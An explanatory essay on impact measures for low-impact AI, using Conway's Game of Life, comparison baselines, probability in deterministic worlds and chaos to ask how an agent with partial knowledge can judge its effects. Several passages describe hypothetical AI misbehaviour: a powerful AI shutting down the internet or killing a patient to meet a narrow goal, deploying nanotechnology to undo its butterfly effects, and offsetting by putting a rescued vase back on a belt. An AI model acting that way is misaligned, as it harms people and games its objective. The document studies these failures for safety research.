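# Judging an agent's impact in a deterministic world it only partly knows

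## The question, seen on the board of Conway's Game of Life

An impact measure puts a number on how much an agent's action changes the world. Researchers in AI safety have mostly wanted to subtract this number from a machine's reward, so that a machine with a narrow task has a reason to leave everything else roughly as it was. Every such measure compares the world after the action with the world as it would otherwise have gone. In a deterministic system, the complete state at one time, together with the laws, fixes the state at every later time. Each action therefore leads to exactly one future, and impact can be measured by counting the differences between two futures. But an agent that does not know the complete state or the laws, or cannot calculate far enough ahead, can only compare its predictions of those futures, and this can give the opposite result from comparing the futures themselves.

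In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong asked readers for mathematical tools that would make the idea of a low-impact AI precise. In a 2012 comment thread, one reader who found the post hard to follow proposed a simpler setting. An AI controls a 5-by-5 patch of a Conway's Game of Life board in some starting state. It can set those 25 cells however it likes, and the effects spread to the rest of the board by the ordinary rules. The reader suggested running the board twice, once with the AI and once without, and counting the cells on which the two runs differ, then asked why that count shouldn't be called the AI's impact. The reader guessed that the example leaves out chance, since Life is deterministic and a real AI would work in a world that is not. The replies identified a different difficulty, which is easier to see once you know how the board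 behaves.

### How one cell spreads

Life is the invention of the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway, and Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, explained it to the public. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. With four or more it dies of overcrowding, with one or none of isolation. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. All cells change at the same moment, and one such change is a tick. There are no dice, and once the starting pattern is down there is no player either, so Life is a deterministic system in the full sense. (Researchers later built a test environment for AI agents, SafeLife, on the same rules.)

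Start with four live cells, three in a column and one to the left of the middle cell. After nine ticks this T-shaped pattern turns into four blinkers, short bars of three cells that flip between upright and flat forever. Now add one cell, just to the right of the top of the column. On the first tick the extra cell gives the middle of the column a fourth neighbour, so the middle cell, which would have lived, dies. The empty square to the right of the middle had exactly three live neighbours and would have come alive; with four it stays empty. The added cell itself has two neighbours and survives. One differing cell has become three. Working through the next ticks by hand gives this:

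| Tick | Live cells without the extra cell | Live cells with it | Cells that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At tick 4 the two boards have equal populations but share only four live cells. Someone who recorded only the population would find no impact then.

The five-cell pattern is the famous R pentomino. According to an addendum Gardner later added to his column, it settles after 1,103 ticks. By then it has sent off six gliders (small patterns that crawl diagonally across the board) and left behind four blinkers, which flip back and forth, and eight blocks, four beehives, a ship, a boat and a loaf, which stay still. Together, the gliders and the figures left behind have 116 live cells, compared with 12 for the T. The one-cell difference at the start therefore grows to a difference of between 104 and 128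 cells.

People who study such systems call this growth damage spreading. They track it with the Hamming distance, which *Cellular Automata* defines as the share of cells on which two configurations differ: h = (1/n) Σ xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ, where ⊕ is 1 if the two cells differ and 0 if they match. In Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so no difference can travel faster than one square per tick (Conway's "speed of light"). After t ticks, all effects of the AI's 5 by 5 patch therefore lie within a square 2t + 5 cells wide. After a thousand ticks that square holds about four million cells, though the damage need not fill it. *Some New Facts of Life* reports that on a board under a stream of gliders, damage grew roughly with the square of time for about ten steps and almost linearly after that.

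The commenters who called the board chaotic were using the word loosely. In the strict sense, chaos means that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the resulting histories are unrelated in detail. Life does not quite fit this definition, because the smallest possible difference is one cell and the speed limit rules out exponential growth for long. Some changes also don't spread at all. A lone cell on empty ground dies at the next tick, and the board is then exactly what it would have been without it. One commenter noted that an AI on such a board could do its job and still leave no trace a million ticks later. *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state* (2014) reports that several studies concluded Life is "slightly subcritical", which roughly means that disturbances tend to die out eventually, but only barely.

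They were right that the size of an effect depends on everything around it. Seven cells in the shape of an H die out on the sixth tick. Move the middle cell of the H up by one square, to make an arch, and Gardner reports that the pattern runs for 173 ticks and settles into blinkers, blocks and ponds, 55 live cells in all. The surroundings don't matter in Rule 90, a one-dimensional automaton that *Classification of Cellular Automata based on the Hamming distance* (2024) discusses. Altering one cell there produces the same nested triangle of differences that a single live cell draws on an empty row, so an agent in Rule 90, unlike one in Life, could state the exact impact of a flipped cell without knowing anything else about the board.

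### What the replies added

One commenter granted that counting squares might work in theory but doubted it would be much use in practice, given the chaos. Another called a direct count not very informative. The complaint seems fair, because if the patch sits in a busy region, an AI that flips one cell for no reason and an AI that builds a machine to overrun the board can both change many squares. The count for the idle flip mostly reflects what happened to be nearby.

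Even in a deterministic universe such as the Game of Life, the AI may have to reason in probabilities. It may not fully know the starting configuration or the laws, or it may care about differences too far in the future for it to calculate.

An AI that sees its own 25 cells and a little of the surroundings cannot tell whether the pattern just beyond its view is an H or an arch. An AI that has watched only sparse boards may never have seen a live cell with four live neighbours, so it may not know that such a cell dies. Limited calculation can prevent prediction even when the agent knows everything about the board and its rules. In 1970 Conway knew the rules and all five cells of the R pentomino, and had a computer program to help him, but after following the pattern for 460 ticks he still could not say whether it would ever stop. More computing settled that case. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments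 Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes the stronger claim that chaos puts some predictions out of reach of any intelligence.

In all these cases the probabilities describe the agent's ignorance. Its belief is its probability distribution over states, laws or futures, given what it knows. Two agents facing the same board can hold different beliefs without either having made a mistake.

### What the number is for

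Nobody needs an impact measure to play Life. The people in the thread wanted one because a powerful machine may carry out a simple instruction in ways its makers never thought to forbid. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals such as making paperclips, filtering the spam in one account or curing one person's cancer. A weak AI will probably pursue these as intended. For a very powerful one, shutting down the internet is a way to filter spam, and killing the patient destroys every cancer cell. One remedy is to write the missing conditions into the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, and so on), but the list has to grow with the machine's power. Armstrong and Levinstein keep the simple goal and penalise the machine for changing the world:

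U = u − μR

The AI maximises U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact weighs. The proposal is for u to be bounded, with a score near the top fairly easy to reach, and for R to be unbounded, so that no success at the task can outweigh an arbitrarily large disruption. For example, the AI in Armstrong's 2012 post gains from each paperclip up to a thousand and from none after that. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 1, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected penalty exceeds 1, because doing nothing incurs no penalty and scores at least 0. R must therefore be above 1 for seizing the world's steel and well below 1 for quietly making a thousand clips.

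A count of differing squares, or of displaced atoms, fails that test. Armstrong and Levinstein call it the "fundamental challenge" that everything done or not done has a physical impact, which compounds over time. The quiet clips and the seizure of the steel therefore both get an astronomical score. One commenter in the thread feared a result worse than uselessness, in which the AI might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto its old course. Another replied that an AI with a bounded task can always do nothing, so it is enough if R reliably assigns a penalty above 1 to an operation of that kind and below 1 to some useful plan. That is correct, but it requires an R that distinguishes the operation from a sneeze, which a raw count does not do.

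Armstrong and Levinstein use the example of a very close election. The AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and so puts Alice in office. The breakfast has a large effect, but they still want its impact to count as low, because many small things could have swung such a close election. They therefore look for changes that the AI could have predicted. Naiff and Goel (2023) reach the same view in *Low-impact agency* with a more everyday example. Lifting a finger can affect the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds so that a different person is born, but people who talk about avoiding side effects do not usually mean effects like this.

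### Compared with what?

Measuring an action's impact also requires a baseline, the alternative course of events with which one compares the action's results. Designers often define the baseline by a null action, which they treat as doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the null action the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Even on the Life board, designers must decide what counts as doing nothing. The AI arguably does nothing to its patch if it leaves the 25 cells to the ordinary rules, but also if it holds them exactly as they are, and these two choices can soon lead to different boards.

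The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began to act. Under this baseline, changes that would have happened anyway count as the agent's impact. A single blinker in a far corner of the board would add four differing cells on every other tick. Krakovna and colleagues show the bad incentive this creates in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline knocks the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish can never return to its starting state.

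Comparing instead with a world in which the agent has never acted removes that incentive. The 5 by 5 thought experiment makes this comparison, and so do Armstrong and Levinstein, whose baseline is a world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. The weakness of this baseline is that it encourages offsetting, in which the agent undoes what it was rewarded for. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

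An agent's impact can also be measured against a world in which it has done everything it has done so far but does nothing from now on. The agent is then penalized once for each action, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the action later. But doing nothing can also cause harm, as in Naiff and Goel's example of a self-driving car that is about to enter a curve and will crash if it does nothing. This baseline also requires the designer to look ahead, because putting a vase on the belt breaks nothing at first. The penalty includes the damage only if the designer simulates both acting and not acting, with the agent idle afterwards, until the vase reaches the end of the belt.

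Running both courses forward is easy with a complete copy of the board, as the reader in the 2012 thread assumed. An agent inside the world has to run its beliefs forward instead. The AI in its 5 by 5 patch knows only its neighbourhood on a large, busy board. It may have good reason to expect that flipping a cell now will change many squares a thousand ticks later. But it can't tell how the flip will affect any one distant square, so it gives that square nearly the same probability of being alive whether it flips the cell or not. Its two predictions therefore barely differ, even though the two worlds differ greatly. Armstrong's proposal compares probability distributions over future worlds, and one of its defenders in the thread insisted that the penalty refers to the AI's current beliefs. This answers the butterfly effect only if a difference in beliefs counts as impact. What does an agent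 measure when it compares two predictions instead of two worlds?

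## Why an agent in a deterministic world needs probabilities

Armstrong's proposal states an agent's predictions as probabilities. Every event in a deterministic world either will happen or won't, but an agent that only partly knows the world can't always tell which. Pierre-Simon Laplace based his account of probability on determinism in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and can calculate what follows. For it, "nothing would be uncertain". He held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of our ignorance. Because the human mind will always remain infinitely far from that intelligence, he argued, it has to use probability, which he considered relative partly to our ignorance and partly to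 our knowledge.

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. In a deterministic world, the complete state, the laws and enough calculation together settle every later event.
2. Any agent inside the world lacks at least one of these, or cannot make full use of them.
3. So for each action it might take, the agent cannot rule out all futures but one.
4. The same action leads to a good result in some of these futures and to a bad one in others.
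5. To choose well, the agent has to weigh the futures against each other, with weights that obey the rules of probability.

The first premise mostly restates the definition of determinism. The second needs checking for each gap in the agent's knowledge, because if better equipment could close every gap, the agent would need probabilities only temporarily. Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise.

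### What the agent lacks

*Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) identifies three powers of Laplace's intellect, usually called his demon. The demon observes the true starting state, knows the true laws, and can calculate any later state as fast as it likes.

With better instruments, an agent can learn more about the starting state, but only up to a point. An AI that reads the 25 cells of its patch and knows Conway's rules can be sure of the middle cell for two ticks, if it leaves the patch alone. For the third tick, it also needs the ring of cells just outside. Wider sensors would help, but information on the board travels at most one cell per tick. A report about a cell a thousand squares away is therefore at least a thousand ticks old when it arrives, and the cell's effects may arrive at the same time. Our universe has a speed limit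 too. Vastola (2020) points out in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* that a demon on Earth would need more than four years to measure a particle in Alpha Centauri. Its measurements would also have finite precision, and in a chaotic system even a tiny error eventually spoils the forecast.

Ignorance of the laws can do more harm than ignorance of the starting state. Frigg and colleagues give Laplace's demon two apprentices, who forecast the density of fish in a pond, ρ, as a fraction of the most it can hold. The junior apprentice believes that next week's density will be 4ρ(1 − ρ). The senior apprentice knows the true rule, which is slightly different, though the two rules' predictions for the coming week never differ by more than 0.005. Neither apprentice knows the exact starting density, so both begin with the same 1,024 possible values close to the true one and apply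 their own rule to each value week by week. Their forecasts still overlap fairly well after two weeks and after four, but hardly overlap after eight. At eight weeks the senior's forecast is still a fair guide to the pond, while the junior's gives high probability to densities that don't occur and almost none to the one that does.

Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest error in a nonlinear model compromises the probabilities it produces. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, agree that this can happen but deny that it usually does. Climate modellers mostly find that small changes to a model's structure change its behaviour little, so the danger has to be checked case by case. In one of their real examples of the danger, a European weather model forecast very accurately, seven to ten days ahead, where Hurricane Sandy would come ashore in New York,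 while an American one forecast that the storm would head out to sea. Their reading seems the better one, since a pond with a single variable can show that a small error in the law may ruin the probabilities, but not how often it does. More observation rules out some candidate laws but never leaves exactly one, because any finite record fits many laws that differ only in situations the agent has yet to meet.

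Better machines help most when an agent has too little computation, as they did for the R pentomino, but they can't always provide enough. Vastola cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that simulating the universe since the big bang would take about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10¹²⁰ bits, and a demon inside the universe could use only part of it to compute. A forecast is also useless if it takes longer to compute than the event takes to happen.

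The usual theory of belief doesn't account well for this gap. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. Under the textbook definition of knowledge, she also knows the two primes, because the product implies them. By the same standard, an agent with the full board and the rules already knows every future cell and should give each one probability 1 or 0. An agent that hasn't finished the calculation can sensibly say "one half", but the standard theory doesn't allow that answer.

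Wolpert mainly studies a fourth gap, which arises because the predictor is part of the world it predicts. He reduces a predictor to two functions of the universe's entire history: X, the question it considers, and Y, its yes-or-no answer. The predictor can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setting of X guarantees a correct answer about whether the quantity has that value. Wolpert proves that every predictor fails to infer some quantity. In his proof, that quantity is the predictor's own answer, and the question is whether that answer will be "no". The predictor can't answer correctly, because saying "yes" makes the correct answer "no", and saying "no" makes it "yes".

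Adding a second demon to answer the question that defeats the first doesn't help, because the pair is itself a predictor with a question it can't answer. Wolpert also proves that two predictors whose questions can be set independently cannot both infer each other's answers. Both theorems hold even in a finite universe without chaos and even for predictors with unlimited computing power, so better equipment can't remove these limits.

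The limit on prediction may still be narrow. In *Physical limits of inference*, which contains an earlier version of these results, Wolpert (2007) claims only that they refute Laplace "in a limited sense". The theorem doesn't rule out a predictor that answers every question about the weather correctly and fails only on questions that depend on its own answers. Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose an event happens exactly when the predictor announces a probability of one half or less for it. If the predictor announces 0.3, the event happens, and if it announces 0.9, the event doesn't. In practice, an AI on a Life board therefore has to forecast its own later choices, among other things.

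### Carrying a belief forward

Laplace uses three urns, A, B and C, to show how probability depends on knowledge. One holds only black balls and the other two only white, and someone is about to draw from C. If you don't know which urn holds the black balls, the probability of drawing a black ball is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if you learn that A holds white balls, and to 1 if you learn that B does too, even though the contents of C haven't changed.

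The same approach works for a world that moves. Let p₀ be the agent's belief about the starting state, and let φₜ be the deterministic map that takes each starting state to the state t ticks later. The probability that the world is then in some set of states A is

pₜ(A) = p₀({x : φₜ(x) ∈ A}),

which is the probability that it started somewhere that leads into A. The map introduces no chance of its own. Where it sends different states to different places, each probability simply moves along with its state. Where several starting patterns end in the same pattern, as often happens in Life, their probabilities add up. An agent that also doubts the law can treat the law as one more part of the state, a part that never changes.

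An agent that acts and observes has to update its belief as it goes. Suppose that in state s the action a leads to the state f(s, a), and that the agent then makes an observation o, which some states would produce and others would not. Its new belief b′ in a state s′ is zero if s′ would not produce o. Otherwise

b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s), summed over all s with f(s, a) = s′,

and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is a simple case of what engineers call a partially observable Markov decision process. Although the hidden state moves without any chance, the agent can't tell which observation is coming, so it can't tell what it will believe next. It must therefore plan as if in a game with dice, where it chooses an action and then, with probabilities that it works out from its present belief, ends up with one new belief or another.

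In a small example, an agent can see the left of two lamps, but a screen hides the right one. Two digits give the lamps' states, left lamp first, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark. The agent considers two possible laws. Under the swap law, the lamps exchange states at every tick. Under the sum law, the left lamp is lit at the next tick if exactly one lamp is lit now, and the right lamp takes the left lamp's current state. The agent gives the swap law probability 2/3 and the sum law 1/3, and treats the four starting states as equally likely.

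| Start | Swap law: tick 1, tick 2 | Sum law: tick 1, tick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00, 00 | 00, 00 |
| 01 | 10, 01 | 10, 11 |
| 10 | 01, 10 | 11, 01 |
| 11 | 11, 11 | 01, 10 |

Before it looks, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the left lamp being lit at tick 2. It then sees that the lamp is lit at the start, which leaves only the two lower rows and raises the probability to 5/6.

Suppose the lamp goes dark at tick 1. Only two possibilities remain: the world started at 10 and follows the swap law, or it started at 11 and follows the sum law. In both cases the state is now 01 and will next be 10. The agent is certain that the lamp will be lit at tick 2, although it has learned nothing about the law.

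Suppose instead that the lamp stays lit at tick 1. Two possibilities remain: the world started at 11 under the swap law, or at 10 under the sum law. In both cases it is now at 11. The agent therefore knows the complete state of its world, including the hidden lamp, but it assigns a probability of only 2/3 to the lamp being lit at the next tick, because 11 leads to different states under the two laws.

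Suppose the agent can flip the hidden lamp before that tick and wants the left lamp to be lit afterwards. If it leaves the state at 11, it succeeds under the swap law. If it flips the right lamp, which gives 10, it succeeds under the sum law. So it should leave the lamp alone if it assigns the swap law a probability above one half, and flip it if the probability is below one half. Two agents that know the present state perfectly may therefore reasonably make opposite choices if they assign the laws different probabilities.

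### Unknown programs and real chance

An observer of the left lamp might drop determinism and suppose that the lamp has a 3/4 chance of being lit at each tick, independently of the past. A determinist can match this forecast by assigning weights to the possible scripts. Over two ticks there are four, and the determinist gives weight 9/16 to lit then lit, 3/16 to lit then dark, 3/16 to dark then lit, and 1/16 to dark then dark. The two observers then agree on the probability of every record, and therefore on every update. The same construction works for records of any length.

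Ray Solomonoff's work on universal induction, which asks how an ideal reasoner should predict when any computable process might be generating its data, uses this idea on the largest scale. The method feeds a universal computer fair coin flips in place of a program and takes the probability of a record x to be the probability that the output begins with x. This gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, without surplus bits at the end, and ℓ(p) is a program's length in bits. Shorter programs therefore count for more. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, each program is deterministic, so taken alone it gives the record a probability of 1 or 0. All the intermediate values come from not knowing which program is running.

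Leonid Levin's construction instead averages over probabilistic hypotheses. It takes every hypothesis νᵢ whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, multiplies it by a positive weight wᵢ, and adds up the results: ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x). Mathematicians already knew that M and ξ differ by at most a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of beliefs. In their proof, a program for the universal computer is a code that picks out one machine, followed by that machine's input. Summing over all inputs turns each machine into a probabilistic hypothesis, with a weight that depends on the length of its code. Conversely, for any of Levin's mixtures, they build a universal computer whose codes have the right lengths to reproduce it.

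We therefore can't tell from an agent's predictions alone whether it believes in real chance or in a deterministic program it hasn't identified. A belief this broad would also solve the junior apprentice's problem at the pond. If the true law is computable, the belief includes it, and with enough data its predictions converge on the right ones. But no computer can calculate this belief exactly, so a real agent has to work with a shorter list of laws, which may not include the true one.

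### From uncertainty to probabilities

An agent that refuses to assign probabilities could instead plan for the worst case, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. With both lamps lit, this rule doesn't favour either flipping the hidden lamp or leaving it, because the left lamp may go dark either way. If flipping costs a cent, an agent following the rule leaves the lamp alone, even when the evidence favours the sum law by 99 to 1. On a large Life board, almost any action, including doing nothing, might lead to ruin in the worst case, and a worst-case impact penalty would then be the same for all of them. The rule makes more sense against an opponent who picks the worst case on purpose.

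The classic argument for probabilities, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about bets. Suppose an agent will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the swap law is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the sum law is true. If it buys both tickets, it pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whichever law holds, so it is sure to lose 20 cents. An agent avoids every such loss only if its prices obey the rules of probability.

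But the argument assumes that the agent has a single price at which it would either buy or sell. An agent that buys the swap ticket only at 40 cents or less, and sells it only at 70 cents or more, avoids this trick without settling on one probability. Philosophers call this kind of belief an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probability distributions. It may describe an agent with little evidence more accurately than a single probability does, but it makes choosing an action harder. If the probability of the swap law is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, leaving the lamp succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 and flipping it with one between 0.3 and 0.6, so the agent needs another rule to choose. An impact measure built on such beliefs would produce a range of values for each action.

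Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s supplies a different argument. Call a strategy beaten if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. When there are finitely many cases and agents may randomise, every strategy that isn't beaten is the best one for some assignment of probabilities to the cases. So an agent that avoids beaten strategies behaves as though it had assigned probabilities, even if it never does so explicitly. The result doesn't show which assignment is right.

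Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends a theorem that turns this into a procedure. To find out how often an action leads to a certain result, a tester lets the agent choose between two buttons. If it presses the first, it must then try to get the result at most k times in n attempts, and if it presses the second, more than k times. The value of k at which the agent's preference switches gives an estimate of the probability, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For an agent that randomises, the theorem requires a success rate of more than half the best possible on every goal of this kind, which is a demanding assumption. This part of the work also assumes that the environment is random and that the agent sees its full state. The result is still evidence against pure worst-case planning, because an agent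 that ignored how likely the results were could not do nearly as well on all these goals.

### Why people agree about coins

A remaining objection is that these probabilities are "only ignorance", so a measure built on them would describe the agent more than the world. Laplace would have accepted that they are only ignorance. But people who know very different things all give a fair coin a probability of one half, which is surprising if that probability only reflects what they don't know.

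Henri Poincaré explained this with the method of arbitrary functions. His example was a spinning wheel with many narrow red and black sectors, but the same reasoning applies to a coin. Suppose a coin starts heads up and spins without wobbling until someone catches it. It shows heads if the number of half-turns, rounded to the nearest whole number, is even. If you line up all possible tosses by their number of half-turns, heads and tails alternate in stripes of equal width. If your belief about the number of half-turns is spread smoothly over many stripes, about half of the probability falls on heads, whatever the belief's shape.

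Suppose two observers have bell-shaped beliefs about the number of half-turns, one centred on about 38 with a standard deviation of 3, the other on 45 with a standard deviation of 2. They disagree about almost every detail of the toss, but both give heads a probability within a few billionths of one half. Even with a standard deviation of one half-turn, the probability is within 0.005 of one half. Observers who can predict the spin more closely than that may disagree noticeably about heads. With a standard deviation of 0.5 half-turns, the probability can be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.69, depending on where the belief is centred.

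The method's answer depends on how wide the stripes are and need not be one half. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued in 2007 that people make coins wobble, that a wobbling coin spends more of its flight with the starting side up, and that it should land on that side about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested this in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) with 350,757 videotaped tosses by 48 people, using 44 kinds of coin. The tossers caught each coin in the hand and started each toss with the side up that had landed up on the previous toss.

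The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, a rate of 0.508 (95% interval 0.506 to 0.509). It landed heads 175,421 times, a rate of 0.500 (0.498 to 0.502). An observer should therefore give heads a probability of one half unless they know which side started up, in which case they should give that side slightly more than one half. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that this knowledge is worth about $19 over a thousand one-dollar bets. Knowing who is tossing would help too, since individual tossers' same-side rates ranged from 0.487 to 0.601. The bias shrank with practice and had almost disappeared after about 10,000 tosses, or about ten hours of flipping.

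The tossers knew the hypothesis, and Bartoš and colleagues can't completely rule out that some tossers influenced the result. Leaving out the four people with the highest rates lowers the overall figure to 0.506 but doesn't remove the effect. The study also recorded only how the coins landed, and the videos were too poor to show whether people with a wobblier toss have a stronger bias. It therefore provides better evidence for the predicted frequencies than for the wobble as their cause.

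Philosophers disagree about whether a number like this should be called a chance. Jonathan Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), argues that it shouldn't, because an outcome with some chance of happening must be possible given the past and the laws, and in a deterministic world only one outcome is. Wayne Myrvold, in *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021), takes a middle position. He considers the different beliefs that agents with limited knowledge could reasonably hold about the initial state. If the dynamics lead all of these beliefs to nearly the same probability for an outcome, he calls that probability an epistemic chance. It still depends on someone's ignorance, but it depends mostly on the dynamics. An agent doesn't have to settle whether this is really chance, but it matters a good deal whether other reasonable agents would get the same number. They would for a coin toss, but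 they might not for the fate of one busy corner of a Life board.

One could try to define an event's probability without any agent, as the share of tiny changes to the actual present that would lead to it. Suppose the actual toss lies in the middle of a heads stripe. All tosses within 0.25 turns of it land heads. The share landing heads is a third within 0.75 turns, three fifths within 1.25 turns and 11 out of 21 within 5.25 turns, and it settles near one half as the range grows. This approach defines a probability in general only if some size of change is large enough to mix the outcomes finely but small enough to leave the world recognisably the same.

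The definition also needs a way to count the changes. On an endless Life board, almost all one-cell changes are too far away to affect a given square within a thousand ticks, so the share depends on how large a region you include. The changes must also be able to alter the outcome in the time available. A one-cell change six squares away cannot affect a square five ticks from now, so if you count only changes at least that far away, the share is still exactly 0 or 1.

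## How quickly knowledge of the future runs out

On a Life board, an agent that sees r squares in every direction around a cell can be sure of that cell for r ticks, so seeing twice as far doubles the time. In a chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in how precisely the agent knows the starting state adds only the same fixed amount of time, which may be seconds or millions of years depending on the system.

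Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered this by accident when he entered weather data into a computer from a printout that had rounded .506127 to .506. According to *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, in Science News, the resulting forecast differed dramatically from the one that used all six digits. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) traced this sensitivity to the equations. In the deterministic systems he studied, solutions that stay within bounds but never repeat are ordinarily unstable, so two slightly different starting states can evolve into considerably different ones.

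### The time a nudge needs and the time a forecast has

The Lyapunov exponent, L, is the rate at which nearby states separate. If two states start a tiny distance apart, then after a time t their distance has grown by a factor of about exp(Lt). Formally,

L = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δₜ/δ₀),

where δ₀ is the distance at the start and δₜ the distance at time t. The inner limit keeps the two states so close together that they never run up against the size of the whole system. A system with several variables has several exponents, and the largest soon dominates. If it is positive and the system stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. The Lyapunov time, 1/L, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

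Now measure every size as a fraction of the system's normal variation, so that two states at distance 1 are about as different as two states picked at random. Suppose an action nudges the state by e. The histories with and without the nudge are about e·exp(Lt) apart at time t, and this reaches 1 when

t = (1/L) ln(1/e).

Suppose also that the agent knows the starting state only to within d. The states it considers possible spread apart at the same rate, so they cover the whole system when

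t = (1/L) ln(1/d).

This second time is the prediction horizon. After it, the agent can say how the system usually behaves, but not what it will be doing at a given moment.

If small differences grow exponentially at rate L, an agent's nudge of size e takes time to have a large effect, and its initial uncertainty of size d takes time to ruin its predictions. The agent can foresee a large effect only between these two times, a window that lasts (1/L) ln(e/d). The window exists only if d is smaller than e. If d is larger, the agent's predictions fail before its nudge has made much difference.

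Dividing d by ten adds (ln 10)/L to the horizon, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, regardless of how much the agent knew at the start. Dividing d by a million adds only six times as much.

The formula is approximate because L is a long-run average, and errors grow faster from some starting states than from others. *Some Mathematical and Numerical Issues in Geophysical Fluid Dynamics and Climate Dynamics* (2007) describes a local version, which averages the growth of many small errors around one state to give a horizon for that state. The formula also assumes that the agent knows the law, which the junior apprentice at the fish pond did not. It covers only what the agent can foresee when it acts, but an agent that keeps measuring can update its forecast and adjust its actions.

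### An example with exact numbers

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. The state x is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At each step the map doubles x and drops the whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The numbers can be pictured on a circle, with 0.999 right next to 0. Small distances on this circle double at every step, so L is ln 2 per step.

In binary notation, the map deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left. An agent that knows the first 20 binary digits of x knows the first 19 digits of the state after one step and none after 20. The state still has infinitely many digits, but the agent never knew any of the ones that are left.

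Suppose an agent can nudge the state by e = (1/3) × 2⁻³⁰, about a third of a billionth, and its belief about the state is uniform over an interval of width d = 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth. The interval doubles in width at each step and covers the circle exactly once at step 20. From then on the belief stays exactly uniform over the circle, because doubling a uniform distribution gives a uniform distribution. The nudge only shifts the interval slightly. Before step 20, the predictions with and without the nudge overlap except for one part in 3,072, and at step 20 both become uniform. The actual histories with and without the nudge keep separating until step 30, when they are a third of the circle apart. They stay exactly that far apart forever, because doubling a third gives two thirds, which is a third of the circle measured the other way round.

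Now swap the sizes, so that e = (1/3) × 2⁻²⁰ and d = 2⁻³⁰.

| Step | Small nudge: distance between histories | Small nudge: width of belief | Large nudge: distance between histories | Large nudge: width of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000003 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000009 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.00098 | 0.0003 | 0.00000095 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | whole circle | 1/3 | 0.00098 |
| 28 | 0.083 | whole circle | 1/3 | 1/4 |
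| 30 | 1/3 | whole circle | 1/3 | whole circle |

With the larger nudge, the histories are a third of the circle apart by step 20, while the agent still knows each to within a thousandth. Its predictions for the two histories don't overlap until step 29. The formula gives a window of log₂(e/d), or about 8.4 steps. After step 30 the agent knows as little as in the first case, although the histories are just as far apart as when it could easily tell them apart.

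### From neurons to planets

Lyapunov times differ enormously between real systems. In 1989, Jacques Laskar estimated a Lyapunov time of about five million years for the inner planets. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after ten million years and about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after a hundred million years. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses a few centuries ahead, but not where on its orbit the Earth will be in a hundred million years. In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the planets' orbits over the next five billion years about 2,500 times, changing Mercury's starting position by less than a millimetre between runs. In about one run in a hundred, Mercury's orbit stretched so far that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun.

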